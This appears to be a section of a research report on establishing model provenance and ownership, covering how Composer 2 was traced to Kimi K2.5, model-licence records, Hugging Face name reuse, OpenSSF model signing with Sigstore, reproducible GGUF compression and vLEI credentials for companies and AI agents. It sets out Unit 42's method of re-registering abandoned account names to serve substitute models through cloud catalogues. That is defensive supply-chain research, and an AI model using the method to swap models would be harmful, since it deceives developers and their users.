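VAIL's own method, which measures how a model responds to fixed inputs, ranked the same three groups in the same order. But with this method, the models built on NVIDIA's own base also had more Qwen neighbours than expected. Qwen models made up 20.4% of their neighbours, compared with 14.9% of the catalogue. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to write training data, which might explain the resemblance, though the study couldn't test this. Cisco's definition doesn't count training on another model's text as a link unless it amounts to formal distillation.

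Outsiders could not have run Cisco's tool on Composer 2, because the tool needs the model's weights and Cursor hasn't released them. Cursor could run it and publish the score, but customers would have to take its word for it. Outsiders could instead have tried a test based on the model's answers, such as Parikh's. If Kimi K2.5 had come out as the closest match, that would have been a good reason to ask Cursor about it.

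Cisco sets a higher standard for declaring two models related. It requires official documentation that names the parent and the method, a check of the weights files, or respected outside analysis. When the evidence is unclear, Cisco labels a model "independent" by default, because a false accusation does immediate harm. Composer 2 would have counted as independent of Kimi K2.5 if Fynn's identifier and the tokenizer had been the only evidence. That label would have been wrong, but the rule gives some protection against false ownership claims. Cursor's technical report later met the standard.

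### What a public licence record would have shown

ScanCode LicenseDB already has a machine-readable record of Moonshot's public licence, *moonshot-ai-modified-mit-2025*, which contains the text for Kimi K2. A program could use it to warn a company about the display condition, but for K2.5 the warning would give the wrong name to display. The record also covers only the public terms, so the warning would have been the same whether or not a private contract had exempted Cursor.

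A more useful record would include the private permission without the whole contract. Here is a hypothetical entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5, with its digest |
| Rights holder | Moonshot AI |
| Licensed party | Anysphere, through Fireworks AI |
| Permitted use | Further training and commercial sale |
| Display of the name | Not required |
| Start date | 1 March 2026 |
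| Signed by | Moonshot AI |

Moonshot's staff could have checked this before posting, and the user on Cursor's forum would have had an answer. Moonshot would have to sign the entry, because one signed only by Cursor would repeat what Robinson had already told people. If registration were voluntary, a missing entry would prove nothing, since Cursor could still have a private contract.

If Moonshot had published the record when the agreement began, competitors could have learned before the launch which model Cursor was using, and customers would have learned that the product depended on a Chinese company's model. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor stayed silent about the model partly because of tension between the US and China, and partly because investors valued Cursor as an AI research company. Customers have a good claim to know the base model once the product is on sale, but they don't need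 to know the price Cursor paid or its plans before launch.

Hashing Anysphere's name alone would not keep it secret before the launch. Few companies can retrain a model with a trillion weights, so a competitor could hash each of their names and look for a match. Moonshot could prevent this by adding a long random number to the name before hashing it. Cursor would keep the number and reveal it when it launched the product or when someone challenged its licence.

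Moonshot's newer licence makes private contracts more important. The July 2026 terms for Kimi K3, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, require some businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The requirement applies if the business and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million over any 12 months. Seven providers were already selling K3 through OpenRouter when Willison wrote, and customers could not tell from the licence which of them needed an agreement or had signed one.

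## Reused model names on Hugging Face and the move to signed models

Composer 2 was identified from a name somebody had typed, and much of the software that uses open models also finds them by name. On Hugging Face, a popular site for publishing and downloading models, names have the form Author/ModelName, where Author is the account of a person or organisation. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that after an account was deleted, anyone could register its name and publish a different model under the old model's full name.

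### How a trusted name came to deliver a stranger's model

When an author deletes a Hugging Face account, software that requests its models gets an error until somebody else registers the name, so users get some warning. If an author moves a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working and users get no warning. If the author then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes precedence over the redirect.

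Unit 42 illustrates this with an invented firm, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Another firm, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes DentalAI's account.

| Stage | Owner of the model | Holder of the DentalAI account | What DentalAI/toothfAIry delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | DentalAI | DentalAI | The original model |
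| After the transfer | Dentalligence | DentalAI | The original, through a redirect |
| After the deletion | Dentalligence | Nobody | The original, through a redirect |
| After a stranger registers the name | Dentalligence | The stranger | The stranger's model |

A developer who wrote "DentalAI/toothfAIry" into a program in the first stage was relying on whoever controlled that account at the time. The name never recorded who owned the model, so it stopped pointing to the model after the move to Dentalligence, and the stranger was able to reuse it.

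The problem also affected people who had never visited Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry are cloud services that let customers choose a model from a catalogue and run it. Both listed Hugging Face models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, Unit 42 registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a test model, which the service then ran in place of the original. Vertex AI showed a green check mark beside models that Google had verified, but the mark meant that the model would run there, not that Google had confirmed its publisher.

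Unit 42 also found reusable names on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, and in thousands of open-source projects. Those projects were exposed, but the only takeovers the team describes are its own tests.

Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans every day for models whose authors have disappeared and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which stops customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. This should catch most abandoned names. But a scan that checks only for missing authors would not detect a name that a stranger registered before the scan ran, because the author would appear to exist.

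The main advice to developers, repeated in SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, is to pin each model to a specific version. Hugging Face identifies every saved version by a hash of its contents and history. A program that requests a particular version of DentalAI/toothfAIry will get either the original files or an error, because someone who reuses the name can't in practice give different files the same hash. Developers can also copy the model to storage they control and search their code for model names, which may appear in default settings and comments.

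Pinning keeps the developer on the model they first chose, even if that choice was a mistake. It also doesn't help with updates, because each new version has a new identifier and the developer has to decide again whether to trust its publisher.

An account name can mislead even if nobody has ever deleted it. Kastner (2025), in *Anyone know who as claimed the Debian organization on HF?*, told a mailing list for Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, that somebody already held the name "debian" on Hugging Face. After contacting Hugging Face, Kastner created a temporary "DebianOrg" account and understood that users registered with a Debian email address would eventually join it automatically. Kastner couldn't join the "debian" account and concluded that it had no link to Debian's internet domain.

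### Signing a model step by step

A signature can connect the files to a publisher wherever the files are stored. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a standard format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, released the software in April 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format that June. It works as follows:

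1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and digest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a small separate file, which travels with the model. The model's own files stay as they were.
5. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares each digest with the manifest.

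Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the process on a small IBM model, Granite 3.2 2B. The check succeeds at first, but fails with the message "Signature mismatch" after the tutorial deletes one settings file.

Signing each file separately would be weaker because, as Red Hat points out, people could mix signed files from different versions, such as January's weights with March's tokenizer, and every signature would still verify. A single signature on the whole list of files prevents this. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that the list also saves time, because a user who needs only some of the files can check just those.

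In symbols, suppose the manifest m contains digests d₁, d₂ and so on, s is the signature and pk is a public key. The basic check has two conditions:

Verify(pk, m, s) = true

SHA-256(fileᵢ) = dᵢ for every file i

Anyone can satisfy both with a key of their own. In Red Hat's tutorial, readers download IBM's model, sign it with their own login and see "Verification succeeded". That is harmless in a tutorial, but it shows that a valid signature on IBM's model need not come from IBM. The user needs a third condition:

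signer(pk) = the signer the user expected

### Three ways to identify the signer

OMS lets publishers choose how to connect a signing key to a signer. The simplest option is a bare key, which has no name attached, so the user has to get the public key from a source they already trust, such as a contract or an earlier meeting. The signature file includes a copy of the public key, but that copy doesn't show who signed the model, because anyone can sign a model and include their own key.

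An X.509 certificate chain adds a name and an authority that vouches for it. NVIDIA uses certificates for its model catalogue, NGC. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, users download the company's certificate from the catalogue's website and give it to the checking software. Someone who downloads both the certificate and the model from the website is trusting it for both. A user who saved the certificate earlier is better protected, because a break-in at the website wouldn't change the saved copy. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, which offer little more assurance than a bare key because signers vouch for their own names.

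Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login:

1. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key only in memory.
2. The publisher logs in through an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or an employer's own login service.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a short-lived certificate linking the public key to that login identity and provider.
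4. The software signs the manifest before the certificate expires.
5. A public log, which people can add to but not rewrite, records the signature, the certificate and the time.

A user can still verify the signature years later, because the log shows that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this option as the default for models, partly because publishers can watch the log for insiders who sign models without permission.

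Sigstore's *Security model* treats a valid login as sufficient "proof of ownership" of an identity. Ownership here means control of an account, not rights in a model. Someone who takes over a publisher's login can get a genuine certificate in the publisher's name. The false signature would appear in the log, but Sigstore leaves it to publishers to look for certificates they did not request.

| Option | What the user must already know | What connects the key to a name | If somebody steals the key or login |
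|---|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The right public key | Nothing in the signature | The publisher has to warn every user |
| X.509 certificate chain | A trusted authority and the expected name | The authority's check | The authority can revoke the certificate, but users have to look for revocations |
| Sigstore | The expected login identity and provider | A successful login | The log reveals the misuse if somebody checks it |

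Sigstore requires the least key management, but its usual checks depend on its public services. A bare key or a company certificate may therefore suit a hospital whose servers have no internet connection.

### Checking IBM's Granite

IBM signs every version of Granite 4.0 that it publishes on Hugging Face. IBM's instructions for checking a Granite model show what the third condition requires in practice. Besides the model and its signature file, the user has to supply two facts:

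- The expected identity is Granite.Preview@ibm.com.
- The expected provider is IBM's own login service.

The check fails if anyone else signed, even if every digest matches. The login provider matters because it confirms the signer's email address. If another provider let people claim addresses without confirming them, a certificate naming Granite.Preview@ibm.com through that provider would be very weak evidence that the address's owner had signed.

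A successful check shows that someone who could log in to IBM's service under that address signed these exact files. The address looks shared, so the signature probably doesn't show which employee signed.

Users also need a reliable source for the expected identity. IBM publishes the identity on its own website. If users took it from the model's Hugging Face page, a stranger who controlled that page could list a different address there, sign with it and pass the check.

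### Would signatures have stopped the reused names?

Suppose DentalAI had signed toothfAIry through Sigstore, using an address at its own internet domain. Here is how different rules would treat three sets of files:

| User's rule | The stranger's model | DentalAI's original files | A new version signed by Dentalligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything with the right name | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
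| Also require a valid signature from someone | Accepted if the stranger signs it | Accepted | Accepted |
| Require DentalAI's signature | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected until the user changes the rule |
| Pin the original version | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected until the user changes the rule |

If the user's software had required a valid signature but accepted one from anyone, the stranger could have signed the substituted model in a minute. Requiring DentalAI's signature would have stopped the substitution, provided that the software also rejected unsigned models. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) makes this point about servers that download models automatically. Anyone who controls the storage can delete the signature, so the server has to refuse to start an unsigned model.

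The last column shows the drawback of the stricter rule. Dentalligence owns the model and has the right to publish a new version, but users who expect DentalAI's signature will reject it. Before they can accept it, they need to learn about the purchase from a source they trust and change the rule. A message on the old Hugging Face page wouldn't be enough, because the stranger could write one too.

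A rule that specifies only the signer is also too loose because, as Kliukovkin notes, it accepts anything the signer has ever signed. Someone who controls the storage could therefore replace the current toothfAIry with an old version that has a known fault, or with another of DentalAI's models. Kliukovkin's proposed rule also specifies the model's name and, where possible, its version. The proposal leaves open how a user can tell whether a correctly signed version is still the current one.

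The expected identity can also be a name that changes owners. If Dentalligence lets DentalAI's internet domain expire, the domain's next owner could recreate the old email address and might be able to log in with it. The dates in Sigstore's log would help, because users could refuse signatures made after DentalAI closed.

Automatic signing by model hubs could bring back the problem of reused names. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle signed each model during upload, using the uploader's identity on the site. It says this makes signing almost effortless and should end the guessing about whether a model came from "Meta" or a spoofed account. But if a site identified signers by account name and let people reuse deleted names, the stranger who registered "DentalAI" would get a valid signature under that name, and it would pass even the strict rule. A site could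 avoid this by retiring deleted names or by putting a permanent account number in the certificate.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Even a signature from the right account doesn't show that the signer owns the model. NVIDIA, for example, illustrates its "Signed" badge with a page for Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature is evidence that NVIDIA published this copy, but NVIDIA's right to distribute Llama comes from Meta's licence.

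The Coalition for Secure AI argues that signing protects intellectual property because, if firm B signs all its models, nobody else can release a model and claim it is B's. This works against impostors, as long as users know that B always signs. It doesn't stop the thief from the hospital, who wants to claim B's model as their own. The signature is in a separate file, so the thief can delete it and add a new one without changing the weights.

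The coalition treats every signed statement as a claim, such as "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". "B owns this model" could be one of these claims, but A could be wrong or lying. The coalition's remedy for a false claim is to trust A less in future, which does little to help a company that has already paid A for the model.

The person using a company's account may also lack the authority to act for the company. An employee may keep a working login for a week after resigning, or use a shared address to release a model that the company's lawyers had told the team to hold back. In both cases, the login still works and the signature is valid. Linking the signer to a registered company and a role there requires another credential, such as the verifiable LEI.

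The signature also doesn't show whether the user may deploy the model. B's signature would still verify after the hospital's licence ended. It would also verify on the thief's server, because the thief can copy the signature file along with the weights. A server can enforce the licence when it loads the model only if it has a current record of who has permission.

### Compressed copies without the maker's signature

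Many people run a compressed copy of a model rather than the files its maker signed. The copy is in a format called GGUF, which suits ordinary computers, and often comes from someone other than the maker. Compression changes the weights, so the compressed file doesn't match any digest in the maker's manifest. The person who compressed it could sign the result, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who had planted a backdoor during compression could produce an equally valid signature.

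Liu and Tsai looked for stronger evidence. If an independent person can repeat the compression and get an identical file, the published copy must be what the stated process produces from the stated weights. They write the process as:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Q is the compressed file, W the original weights, θ the compression recipe and C the calibration data, which helps determine where precision matters most. M covers other parts such as the tokenizer, and E is the computing environment, including the compiler and its settings. The independent person runs T on the same inputs and compares the result's digest with Q's.

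An August 2026 review of the 200 most downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face found that 198 contained model files, and none recorded all the inputs needed to repeat the compression. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the environment, so publishers would have had to describe it elsewhere.

The missing records seem to hinder reproduction more than any real randomness does. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four collections that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common compressed format. They then worked out two missing details: how strongly to compress each part of the model, and whether the compiler merged multiplication and addition into a single step, which slightly changes the rounding. With those details, 7 of 8 compressed files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor.

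An exact match is better evidence of descent than a fingerprint because no one has to choose a threshold for what counts as a match. But it doesn't show that the original weights, W, were the right starting point. If someone had tampered with W, a correctly performed compression would reproduce the tampering.

### Adoption in 2026

Some large publishers now routinely sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in NGC since March 2025. IBM signs Granite, though it still describes signing as "an experimental feature" in its instructions.

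Signature checking has lagged behind signing. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that adoption by publishers is real, but that enforcement when servers download models "remains manual". Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models on servers, and the proposal was still under review at the time. A separate add-on from Red Hat can check signatures on servers where an administrator has switched it on.

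Hashing a model's files during the download takes too little time to justify skipping the check. In Kliukovkin's tests with 140 GB of files, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights, it added less than 0.1% to the time. Hashing them afterwards raised the time from 37 minutes to 57, because the server had to read everything from disk again. These figures don't include the signature check, which Kliukovkin had not yet timed.

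Getting the rule right may be harder. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026), a study of five signing systems that identify signers by login, found that policy and configuration were a prominent source of problems. The rule naming the expected signer keeps the stranger out, but if an administrator accidentally allows any signer, every check will still pass. The study recommends tools for testing such rules before use and error messages that name the failed condition.

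### Signatures that age

A model can stay in use for longer than its signature stays trustworthy. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of software that people run for 20 years with a signature that may become unreliable within 10. Sigstore originally relied almost everywhere on one signature algorithm, ECDSA with the P-256 curve. This was deliberate, because systems that let a file specify its own algorithm have allowed attackers to choose a weak one, or none at all. Trail of Bits has helped make the algorithm replaceable. The people running the system choose it from an approved list, so the signed file still can't specify it.

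This work became more urgent in December 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, so readers can't tell whether they include ECDSA or RSA, which most certificate chains use. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued three days earlier with Amazon, Apple, Google and four other companies, calls for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography across the internet.

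If attackers could break a signature algorithm, they could forge a publisher's signature on any file. It would be worse if they broke the algorithm behind an authority's certificate, because they could forge certificates in any name that users trust the authority to confirm. SHA-256 digests use different mathematics and might well remain secure. A hospital that verified its model in April and recorded the digest 9f2c…41 could still check its own copy against that digest, but could no longer trust the signature on a new download.

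Old signatures would keep some value if independent evidence showed when the publisher made them. A 2025 entry in Sigstore's log would show that a signature existed before the break, provided other people had kept copies of the log. A signature made with a bare key has no such record by default, and a forger could put any date on a new one.

The replacement algorithms produce much larger signatures. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) lists signature sizes of 70 to 72 bytes for ECDSA and 3,309 bytes for ML-DSA-65, one of the new standards. A few extra kilobytes are negligible next to a model of many gigabytes, but they add up in a public log with an entry for every signature. Transparency.dev's *Simplicity through Transparency*, a summary of a conference talk, cites the added storage and network load and presents a redesign of Sigstore centred on the log.

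Sigstore (2025) planned to let people experiment with ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm, in their own signing software before changing its central services. It has since decided to keep its public log on the older version for now. Moving to the newer log and moving to post-quantum cryptography will both require changes to users' software, and the project wants to limit the disruption. It has said it will announce its post-quantum plans separately.

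Publishers can protect existing models by re-signing the same manifest with a new algorithm before the old one fails, without changing the weights or their digests. But DentalAI has closed, so the new signature on toothfAIry would have to come from Dentalligence, and users would need evidence of the purchase to know why they should accept it.

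## Linking a signing key to a legal entity with the verifiable LEI

Before users accept Dentalligence's signature on toothfAIry, they need to know that the signer is a real company and the one that bought DentalAI. Neither a key nor an email address can show this. Sigstore can show that somebody logged in as Granite.Preview@ibm.com, but a regulator imposing a fine or a person bringing a lawsuit needs a legal entity, such as a company or a public body, with its own rights and duties and officers who can act for it. A domain name isn't specific enough, because many companies in one group may share it and only one may have signed the contract.

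### From a company number to a credential

Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) issuers assign each company a 20-character code and check its details, usually against an official company register. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) accredits the issuers and publishes the LEI records. According to *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026), the system covers more than 3.4 million entities and shows "who is who" and "who owns whom".

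The second question is about parent companies. DentalAI's record might name Dentalligence as its parent, which would support Dentalligence's account of the purchase. It wouldn't show whether DentalAI still owned toothfAIry at the time of the purchase. Nor would it show who ultimately controls Dentalligence, which is covered by beneficial-ownership filings.

LEIs are public, so anyone can copy firm B's code onto a model's web page. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) is a signed digital credential that lets a company prove a code is its own. GLEIF's *vLEI Ecosystem Governance Framework* (2026), updated in March, defines the parties to a chain of credentials:

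1. GLEIF gives a credential to a qualified issuer, an organisation it has approved for this work.
2. The qualified issuer gives a credential to a legal entity, such as firm B.
3. On B's instructions, the qualified issuer gives a credential to a person with an official role at B, such as its managing director.

Each credential references the one before it, so a checker can follow the chain back to GLEIF. This works much like the certificate chains used to authenticate websites, but it identifies a legal entity by number and an officer by name.

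### The identity checks

A similar identity check takes place at every step. An examiner first confirms a person's identity from documents, following a US government standard, or accepts a national digital ID such as Singapore's Singpass. The two then meet on a live video call:

1. The examiner checks the person's legal identity against the ID.
2. They exchange their cryptographic identifiers, for example with a QR code.
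3. The examiner sends a message that is unique to the call.
4. The person signs it with their private key, and the examiner verifies the signature on the spot.

The call links a particular key to a person whose name has been confirmed. GLEIF bans video filters and avatars during the call, and nobody may display a password on screen.

For the first link, under GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), GLEIF puts at least two of the qualified issuer's representatives through this check. It also reviews the organisation's finances, operations and technology. This takes about three months, and GLEIF reviews the issuer again every year. GLEIF's *vLEI Issuer Qualification Agreement Appendix 5 Qualified vLEI Issuer Service Level Agreement* (2026) bases the first review on a questionnaire that candidates fill in about themselves, although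 GLEIF also examines supporting documents and a test run. Qualified issuers may also issue company credentials to themselves, under GLEIF's oversight. A careless issuer could therefore weaken every chain that passes through it.

For the second link, the qualified issuer confirms that the person who signs the contract for B has authority to do so. That person then appoints B's authorised representatives. GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) recommends appointing at least three if the company has enough suitable people. If B has two or more, at least two must sign before B can use its company credential, so stealing one person's key isn't enough to act as the company. The qualified issuer also needs two staff members, one to create the credential and another to approve it.

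The third link requires evidence of the person's role. B's representatives first send the qualified issuer an authorisation credential, a signed instruction to create the role credential. Under GLEIF's *Legal Entity Official Organizational Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2026), the issuer must then confirm the person's name and role from an official public source, such as a certified copy from a business register. If that isn't possible, the issuer can accept documents such as notarised articles of association or board minutes, but not a page on B's own website. Without either kind of evidence, it must refuse the official credential, and B may ask for a credential for a functional role instead.

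The person must also agree to let GLEIF publish their name and role on B's LEI page. This makes the credential easy to find but may put off some of the engineers who sign models.

### A full chain for one model

Suppose B signs the model it bought from firm A. B's managing director signs the manifest, which contains the digest 9f2c…41, with the key named in the director's role credential. This isn't one of the three ways of identifying a signer that OMS offers, so the hospital would need extra software to follow the chain. It would check the following links:

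| Link | What it establishes | Who vouches for it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digest | The hospital's file is the one in the manifest | Anyone who has the file | Any change to the file |
| Signature | The director's key signed the manifest | Anyone with the public key | A thief steals the key |
| Role credential | The key belongs to B's managing director | The qualified issuer, on B's instructions | The director leaves |
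| Company credential | B controls this LEI | The qualified issuer, which GLEIF has approved | B's LEI lapses, or the issuer loses its approval |
| LEI record | The code belongs to a company with this name and register number | The LEI issuer | The record goes out of date |
| Company register entry | B legally exists | The state | B dissolves or merges into another company |

The vLEI limits the damage from a stolen key by making people commit to their next key in advance. Each party has a log of its keys, and each entry contains the current public key and a digest of the next one. The log accepts a new key only if:

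H(new key) = the digest in the previous entry

A thief who steals only the director's current private key can't replace it, because they don't have the next key. The director can switch to that key and lock the thief out. Until then, the thief can sign any model as B's managing director.

If the director leaves or changes jobs, B must revoke the role credential. The qualified issuer keeps the credential in force until B gives notice, so a former director could still sign if B forgets. However, the role appears on a public page, and anyone can challenge the entry. The qualified issuer aims to deal with challenges within 15 days.

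Companies must renew their LEIs every year. If B forgets, the qualified issuer has 24 hours from the published change of status to revoke B's company credential, and GLEIF specifies that the role credentials below it will then fail too. B still exists and still owns the model, so a failed check may mean only that B missed a renewal. Signatures made before the revocation remain valid, but the hospital would need evidence of when the director signed, such as an entry in a public log.

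A merger breaks the chain in the same way. If B merges into firm C, B's LEI is no longer active and the qualified issuer has to revoke B's credential. The LEI record can name C as B's successor, which helps the hospital find the company it should now deal with. It doesn't show that C owns the model, because B could have sold it to somebody else before the merger.

The chain can also fail above B. If GLEIF terminates a qualified issuer's approval, existing credentials stay usable for 90 days while companies find another issuer. GLEIF stops the terminated issuer from revoking credentials during that time. If B's director left in those 90 days, B would have to revoke its own authorisation credential, which comes before the role credential in the chain. A checker who verified the whole chain would then reject the director's signature.

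### The second Stripe

A correct company name can still belong to a different company from the one the user has in mind. In December 2017, the researcher Ian Carroll incorporated a company in Kentucky called "Stripe, Inc", the same name as a well-known payments company incorporated in Delaware. He then got an extended-validation certificate for a website, which a certification authority issues only after checking that the company legally exists.

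The company cost $100 to set up and the certificate cost $77, according to Willison's *12th December 2017* (2017). Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes Carroll as saying he spent less than an hour on the whole process. Apple's Safari browser displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the site's address, so a fraudster could have used any domain.

The certificate was accurate, because Carroll's company was called Stripe. Comodo, which had issued it, revoked it in March 2018, according to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe*. By April another authority had issued the company a new one. When Hardeman (2018) complained about this on a Mozilla mailing list, Ryan Sleevi replied that the new certificate fully complied with the rules for extended validation.

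A register number can distinguish the two companies. The payments company later registered in Kentucky too, and the Kentucky Secretary of State's *Annual Report* (2019) lists it as company 1034783, with Delaware as its state of origin. A number like this is unique only within one register, so the checker also needs to know which register assigned it. An LEI is unique worldwide, so if both companies had one, the codes would differ.

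But a unique code helps only people who know which code to expect. Carroll's company could have applied for its own LEI and then a vLEI. GLEIF has a procedure for single-employee companies that lets one person be the company's representative, its only signatory and the holder of the official role. Every credential in the chain would pass verification. If the checking software displayed only the company's name, users could make the same mistake as Safari's users. The hospital should take B's LEI from the signed licence and have its software compare it with the LEI in the vLEI.

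GLEIF warns that a valid vLEI credential does not certify that a company is honest, safe to do business with or compliant with any law.

### Identifying a claimant without proving title

The thief who copied B's model could set up firm T, get it an LEI and a vLEI, and, as T's managing director, sign the same manifest. Firm A could have signed it in January through its own credential chain. The digest 9f2c…41 would then have valid signatures from A, B and T, all properly identified companies, and the hospital couldn't tell from the signatures that B is the owner. The vLEI's identity checks cover IDs, company registers and board minutes, but not the contract under which B bought the model.

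The chain would still help B a great deal, because B would know which company was claiming its model, where that company was registered and who had signed. Under GLEIF's rules, a company also assumes liability for its officers' misuse of their credentials. A thief would probably not want to disclose this information or accept that liability, so a marketplace that required a vLEI from every seller might deter some thieves.

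Officers of A and B could also use their vLEIs to sign a transfer containing the model's digest. That would be good evidence that A had agreed to the sale, though not that A had owned the model.

The European Union has a similar tool with more legal force, the qualified electronic seal. Under the eIDAS regulation of 2014, a company gets a certificate from a provider that a national authority supervises, keeps the signing key in an approved device and seals files with that key. The certificate contains the company's name and, where applicable, its registration number. EU law presumes that a sealed file is unaltered and comes from the company named in the certificate, so anyone who disputes this has to produce evidence.

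A vLEI doesn't carry this presumption by itself, but its role credential identifies the officer who signed, whereas a seal identifies only the company. Neither proves ownership of the model. If T put a qualified seal on the stolen model, the law would presume that T had sealed the file, not that T owned the model.

### Credentials for AI agents

GLEIF also wants companies to use the vLEI for AI agents. Kech argues that a key in a chip, like a model identifier, doesn't show who is accountable, because it can prove that an agent is running on a particular device but not that the agent represents a licensed importer in Rotterdam.

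Kech also argues that companies should adopt organisational identity now because research on identifying models is not yet in production. GLEIF, which Kech runs, would benefit if they did. The claim that model identification is not in production is too broad if it includes digests and signatures, which NVIDIA and IBM already use for their models, but it is more plausible for methods that track a network as it changes. Companies have good reason to adopt both organisational identity and model identification, because the vLEI doesn't show which model an agent is running.

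*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, by Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), separates an agent's identity from its model. In this design, each agent has a decentralised identifier (DID), a code derived from a public key without the help of a central registrar. Two agents, X and Y, that run the same release of a model have the same model hash but different identifiers:

modelHash(X) = modelHash(Y)

DID(X) ≠ DID(Y)

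Somebody who copies X's model therefore doesn't get X's credential. Ramil and colleagues prove this by considering two ways a copier could try to pass as X. If the copier claims X's identifier, they need a signature from X's private key, which they can't forge unless the signature scheme is broken. If they use their own identifier, it leads to them instead of X. The proof assumes that the copier doesn't have X's private key, so it doesn't apply if X's operator keeps the key on the same server as the weights and a thief copies both.

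The copier can still create a new agent and register the same model hash for it. In this design, the "owner" is the human responsible for the agent, represented by another decentralised identifier. Anyone can generate such an identifier, so it can't be traced to a company or a verified person unless someone trustworthy has issued a credential linking them.

Griffin, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Payments*, propose connecting agents to companies through an Agent Mandate Credential, which would come below the role credential in the vLEI chain. Their working paper, which GLEIF published but doesn't treat as an official position, gives the example of a company's treasury:

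1. The chief financial officer, who has a role credential, issues a mandate to a software agent. It allows currency transfers up to a set amount for a set period.
2. The agent's identifier is recorded in the officer's key log, which ties the agent to that officer from the start.
3. The agent sends a payment instruction together with the whole chain of credentials.
4. The payment provider verifies the chain, checks that nobody has revoked the mandate and confirms that the payment is within its limits.

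The credential doesn't yet have a data format, and payment providers have no standard way to check it. Griffin and colleagues also leave open whether an agent may pass its authority to other agents, and how to confirm that the running agent still has the configuration the officer authorised. The payment provider could therefore verify the mandate without knowing which model had chosen the payment. The mandate covers only what the agent may do for the company, so it would be just as valid if the company had copied the agent's model without a licence.

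*AGTP Binding to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI and vLEI)*, an Internet-Draft by Hood (2026), puts the LEI in an agent's identity document. AGTP is Hood's proposed protocol for communication between agents. The identity document's "owner_id" field could contain "lei:" followed by a company's LEI. "Owner" here means whoever is accountable for the agent's existence and operation, and this owner need not own the model the agent uses.

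Under the draft, if this field contains only an LEI, a checker learns that the issuer of the agent's document named a company as the owner and that the company is in GLEIF's records. A dishonest issuer could enter any bank's code. With a full vLEI, the checker learns that the company has a credential tied to this agent and, if the chain includes role credentials, which officer authorised it. If GLEIF's records are unreachable, the result is "indeterminate", and the checker must not treat it as valid.

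Hood's proposal is an individual draft, dated 30 October 2026, that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed. It will expire on 3 May 2027 unless Hood updates or replaces it. The draft also appears to misuse one of GLEIF's credentials. It has an officer use an authorisation credential to approve an agent, but GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0 Glossary* (2026) defines that credential as an instruction to issue or revoke role credentials. An Agent Mandate Credential would fit better, but its format still has to be specified.

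## Granting and withdrawing permission to run a model

A credential chain can show that firm B's managing director signed a statement, but the hospital also needs that statement to grant it something. A complete deployment authorisation covers who gives the permission, which model it applies to, who may run the model, where, for what purpose and until when. B could write its licence to the hospital as a signed record:

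| Part | Entry | Can a digest fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who permits | Firm B, with its LEI | No |
| Which model | 9f2c…41 | Yes |
| Which operator | The hospital, with its LEI | No |
| Where | Servers at the hospital's own site | No |
| For what purpose | Drafting clinical notes, no resale | No |
| Until when | 1 April to 30 June 2026 | No |
| Signature | B's managing director | No |

B could add a digest of the full contract, but that would only identify the document the record refers to. B and the hospital can renegotiate every other entry without changing the weights.

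A record whose model entry lists only 9f2c…41 doesn't cover the hospital's fine-tuned version, whatever the contract allows. B could add "and versions that the hospital fine-tunes from it", but software couldn't check that condition by comparing digests.

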